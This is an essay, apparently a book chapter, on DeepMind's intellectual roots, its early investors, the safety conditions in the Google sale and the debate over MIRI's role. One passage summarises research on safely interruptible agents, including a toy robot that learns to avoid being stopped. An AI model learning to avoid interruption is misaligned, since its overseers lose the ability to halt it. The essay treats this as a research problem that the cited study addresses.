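AIXI was one of five reasons Hassabis gave for starting DeepMind when he did. The others were deep learning, which hardly anyone in industry had noticed; a belief that reinforcement learning could scale up; new knowledge about the brain; and the cheap graphics chips that the games industry had made available. He called AIXI a theoretical proof of universal intelligence, but it is a definition, and the theorems about it are weaker than that phrase suggests. He gave this account twelve years after DeepMind started, when he knew which of the five had turned out to matter.

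Legg, too, had been looking beyond AIXI before the company existed. The abstract of his March 2010 Oxford seminar, Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), proposes that the parts of the brain that scientists already understood offered useful ideas for designing a general AI. It mentions AIXI only in the note about his career. In his Halloween talk he had described experiments on genetically modified mice, in which researchers could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off to find out what those parts did.

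The discovery about dopamine mattered to Hassabis because it showed that animals really learn in a way that resembles reinforcement learning. Professors had told him that learning machines were a dead end, and he said that when nobody knows how to carry out a project, researchers need any evidence that can guide them or give them confidence. AIXI served the same purpose by showing that an agent driven only by reward could in principle be extremely intelligent. The dopamine research in monkeys showed that something similar worked in practice, though neither result specified what code to write.

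Neuroscience is more visible in DeepMind's papers than AIXI, but its contribution is easy to exaggerate. The *Nature* paper compares training on stored moves to the way the hippocampus appears to replay recent experiences during rest, which is close to what Hassabis had studied. However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had invented the technique for simulated robots by 1992, so DeepMind did not have to get it from neuroscience.

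Neural networks contributed most directly to the Atari agent, through researchers who had worked on them elsewhere. Mnih had done his doctorate with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Graves had worked there after leaving Schmidhuber's group, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had studied with Yann LeCun in New York. Martin Riedmiller had already combined Q-learning with neural networks in Germany. These researchers could still have built the agent if Legg had never met Hutter. It is much less certain that they would have come together at a company that openly aimed at general intelligence, because Legg's work on AIXI had done much to convince him that this was a respectable goal.

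### Where the theory did arrive

DeepMind eventually used context trees in an agent, though in a supporting role. Its Atari program had failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. Random moves almost never get that far. In 2016 Bellemare, Schaul and four colleagues gave the program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. To measure how familiar a screen was, they used a prediction model based on context-tree switching, which Veness and Hutter had helped develop as a successor to context-tree weighting.

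The difficulty is that almost every screen is new if one counts exact copies. The team instead asked how much the model's probability for a screen rises after it has seen that screen once more. If the probability is $\rho$ before and $\rho'$ after, the program acts as if it had seen the screen

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

times already. If the probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.02, the count is about 1. If it rises only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the count is about 99. The bonus shrinks roughly with the square root of the count, so the first screen earns about ten times as much as the second. With the bonus, the program explored 15 rooms of the game, compared with two without it. This is a real line of descent from the AIXI approximation to a DeepMind program, although the trees only measured novelty and a neural network still chose the moves.

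Hutter's own arrival brought the theory closer to current systems. In a 2023 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane*, Hutter, Legg, Veness and others trained 20,910 neural networks on 15 kinds of problem, such as reversing a string, and tested them on longer inputs. Some networks failed however much training they received, because they lacked the right kind of memory. Solomonoff's predictor has no such gaps because every program is available to it. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Hutter, Orseau, Veness and others ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. They wanted the networks to learn to approximate Solomonoff's method, and larger networks generally came closer.

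Hutter's former students and co-authors also became prominent in DeepMind's safety research. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, is about how to stop a machine from learning to avoid interruption. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. If rain forces people to stop it on half its trips outside, carrying brings an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning can avoid this bias, because it can learn the value of the best action even when someone forces it to take another. They also proved that an ideal agent much like AIXI can be made safely interruptible in deterministic worlds if it explores in a suitable way.

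Leike and Legg then worked with researchers at OpenAI on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which a program behaved better, and a neural network learned a reward from their choices. With under an hour of comparisons, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. The method later became a standard part of training language models. It addresses the old problem of telling a reward-driven machine what people want, but its main ideas did not come from Hutter's equations.

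Hutter returned directly to the safety question in a November 2024 talk, which *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists as "ASI Safety via AIXI". The abstract presents his theory as a mathematical account of the most powerful form that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could take.

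## How DeepMind's founders met their first investors

DeepMind could hire these researchers because a few investors were willing to pay for years of work without a product. The first large investor was Peter Thiel, who had supported the Singularity Institute since the winter of 2005. Legg and Hassabis reached him in August 2010 through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The people involved give different accounts of how much the institute did to bring the founders and Thiel together, and its leaders have come to doubt that it should have helped.

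### Two talks in San Francisco

At the Summit, held on 14 and 15 August, Legg gave a talk titled "Universal measures of intelligence" (*Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*, 2010). He presented an early version of the test that he and Veness published the following year. The test scores an agent by its average reward over many small environments.

Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post of 17 August 2010, called Legg's talk the most interesting of the conference. The blogger reported that the test ran automatically on more than 1,000 environments and that Legg had used it on the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI. Legg said that he had done much of the work in the previous week and that specifying the set of possible environments would take a 50-page paper.

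Hassabis talked about the brain. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that Hassabis rejected two existing approaches to general AI. He thought programmers who wrote down the rules of thought had failed because the mind is too subtle to describe that way. He thought researchers who copied the brain's physical wiring were working at the wrong level, like someone trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He wanted to imitate the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles.

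His opening slide carried the name DeepMind, which nobody had mentioned in public before. The company did not legally exist yet. Its first accounts begin on 23 September 2010, when it was called Friars 2022 Limited, but Hodson gives 15 November as the official founding date. The founders may have taken over a ready-made company on the later date, which is a common way to start a business in Britain.

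### A minute with Thiel

Hodson calls the lecture an "alibi". Hassabis really needed one minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel's ties to the institute were by then well established. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates them from December 2005, when he began matching donations in the fundraiser that led to his $100,000 gift. He joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006, and he and his foundation remained important donors until 2015.

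Hassabis spoke briefly with Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight instead of his company, according to a *New York Times* article cited by Business Insider. Players usually value the two pieces equally, although a bishop can cross the whole board in one move but stays on squares of one colour, while a knight moves only a short distance but can eventually reach any square. Legg had brought AIXI to the Summit, but in this account the chess conversation impressed Thiel, who agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day.

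This version also leaves out the institute. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that the institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organized. They do not name the person who made the introduction. Soares became the institute's executive director only in 2015, so the recollection is presumably Yudkowsky's or a longer-serving colleague's.

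Both versions could be true. Someone from the institute may have introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Hassabis then had to hold his attention. Legg was the more likely link to the institute, since he had known Yudkowsky from the mailing lists since at least 2003. Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to invent an introduction they are unhappy about, though the claim gives the institute a larger role in history. Even if nobody made a formal introduction, the institute ran the event that brought Hassabis to California and gave him a reason to meet Thiel.

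The accounts differ on several smaller points as well.

| Point | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Title of Hassabis's talk | "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" (Hodson) | "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI" (*Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*) |
| What Hassabis spent a year on | Getting an invitation to the Summit (Hodson) | Preparing for his meeting with Thiel (Business Insider) |
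| Where the founders met Thiel | At a party at his home (Business Insider) | At the conference (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
| Thiel's first investment | £1.4 million (Hodson) | About $2.25 million (Business Insider) |

The two sums are equivalent because a pound was worth about $1.60 at the time. Some retellings give $1.85 million, which is £1.4 million converted at a more recent exchange rate. Others mistakenly place the whole Summit at Thiel's house, where only the party was held.

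### What the investors wanted

Thiel did not share Yudkowsky's worries about AI. Hodson reports that in a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He said the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. A year later he met DeepMind's three founders, who proposed to bring the singularity closer.

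Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, also had an ordinary commercial motive. Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm and another co-founder of PayPal. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Nosek argued for DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets, since the best returns in venture capital come from companies that look improbable at first. Nosek joined DeepMind's board.

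The first round raised £2 million, 70% of it from Thiel's side. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to let it stay in London. No account of the round mentions any condition about safety.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better example of an investor who feared what DeepMind was trying to build. People often name him with Thiel as one of the original funders, but he wrote in an online comment that he took no part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth roughly $6 million at the price Google later paid. At about the time he began investing in DeepMind, Tallinn was also funding research on the dangers of AI. Between December 2010 and January 2011, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000.

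Tallinn did not say in his comment why he invested. Elon Musk, another DeepMind investor, told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on what was happening in AI, not to earn a return. He said he thought AI might turn out to be dangerous.

A shareholder learns more than an outsider, and the founders may listen to him. But an investor with 1% of the shares cannot block a decision, and his money pays for the research whether or not anyone takes his advice. Musk discovered how little influence he had when Google tried to buy DeepMind in 2013. According to Mallaby, he told Hassabis that Google's co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI, and tried with Nosek to arrange a rival purchase. They never made a formal offer.

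DeepMind's third round, also in 2013, raised just over $25 million. According to Mallaby's biography, the company had hoped to raise $65 million with Founders Fund as the main investor, but the firm's partners withdrew from that role because DeepMind had no product and no plan to earn money. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, and Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, put in $13.6 million. All the other investors together, including Tallinn, provided only a few million. DeepMind had raised more than $50 million in total by then, which implies that the second round brought in over $20 million.

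### Safety conditions in the sale to Google

Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million and Mallaby as $650 million. They also disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, while Mallaby writes that it had just raised less than half of what it wanted.

Hassabis had a scientific reason to sell DeepMind. Page told him that he could otherwise spend most of his career building the computing resources that Google already owned. Hassabis later said that Facebook had offered more money, but that he wanted a buyer who understood why AI would matter more than other technologies.

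This sale was the first time concern about risk led to a formal arrangement. In TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby says two of the founders' conditions were that Google could not use the technology for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee it. In his biography he adds that DeepMind would stay in London and run its own research. Suleyman pressed hardest for the ethics and safety board, according to *Book Review*.

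Hodson learned of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior London barristers had drafted and both companies had signed in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind created. A source close to both companies said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it.

The board Hodson describes includes the founders, so it would partly supervise itself and be less independent than the committee Mallaby describes. It would also take control only of AGI, whereas Mallaby's could rule on how Google used DeepMind's technology from the start. Somebody would therefore have to decide when a system had become AGI, and the people building it might not agree.

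Neither version had much effect. According to Mallaby, the board met once, and Google never published its members' names. In 2018 Google issued general AI principles, which took over the board's role. In 2024 DeepMind employees signed an open letter against the company's military contracts, appealing to the 2014 promise. In February 2025 Google revised its principles, removing the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the post announcing the revision.

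DeepMind's medical work is a better-documented example of the same difficulty. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and appointed an independent panel to review the division. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Hodson's sources say Bracken was worried that the panel was only for show, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought the panel provided unusually strong oversight because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticize the company in public.

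In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed. The panel could comment on these changes but could not stop them.

Hassabis has since told Mallaby that safety does not depend on governance structures, and that a board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. He may be right, but the 2014 board is poor evidence for this because it met only once and was hardly tested. It does show that the founders could not make Google keep an oversight body going after they sold the company.

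### Did the institute make a mistake?

Yudkowsky and Soares now regard some effects of the institute's work with "ambivalence or regret", including the introduction to Thiel. They also mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once claimed Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". They add that if this is true, it happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was a terrible idea.

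Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues more generally that people who want to slow AI down because they fear it have so far only sped it up, and are on course to do so again. DeepMind fits his argument well, since a conference the institute ran on the future of AI helped the new company find most of its first £2 million, and its success then drew others in. Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, after failing to keep DeepMind away from Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Hassabis responded by telling Mallaby, "This is war." TBPN Digest places the remark in the week ChatGPT became popular, while *Book Review* has a similar one from five months later.

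Defenders of the institute's role answer that somebody was going to build advanced AI, and that it was better for the leaders to be people who took the danger seriously. Legg had called AI his greatest worry for the century at a time when most researchers would not discuss the subject. He helped build a safety group at DeepMind, and without such a company the lead might have gone to a trading firm, or to a large technology company whose researchers had never thought about the danger. This defence became somewhat weaker when Google acquired DeepMind, although the safety researchers joined Google as part of the acquisition.

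It is hard to tell how much the introduction sped up AI development. Thiel's money mattered a great deal to DeepMind, because few investors in 2010 would have considered a company with that goal, but it mattered less to the field as a whole. DeepMind probably hastened the race more by alarming its rivals than by supplying their methods. Neural networks became much better at recognizing images in 2012 through work at the University of Toronto, and large companies began hiring the people who knew how to train them. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers outside DeepMind in 2017.

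The safety research is also hard to judge as helpful or harmful overall. Leike and Legg's work with OpenAI on learning from human preferences later helped make language models pleasant enough to sell to millions of people, which brought in more money and more competitors.

Even with better facts, the two sides would weigh them differently. Suppose having careful people in the lead lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, and each extra year of preparation lowers it by one. The introduction was then a good idea only if it brought superintelligence forward by less than three years. Nobody knows the real numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the benefit of having careful people in the lead near zero, because they believe any company that builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods will kill everyone, however good its intentions. Anyone who thinks a careful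 developer could succeed where a careless one would fail has much more reason to be glad that Legg and Hassabis found their investor.

According to the history on its website, the institute, now called MIRI, was started by Yudkowsky and his co-founders in 2000 to speed up progress towards AI more intelligent than people. MIRI now says that its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has worked out how to make such machines safe. The history includes the Singularity Summit, but not the introduction to Thiel.
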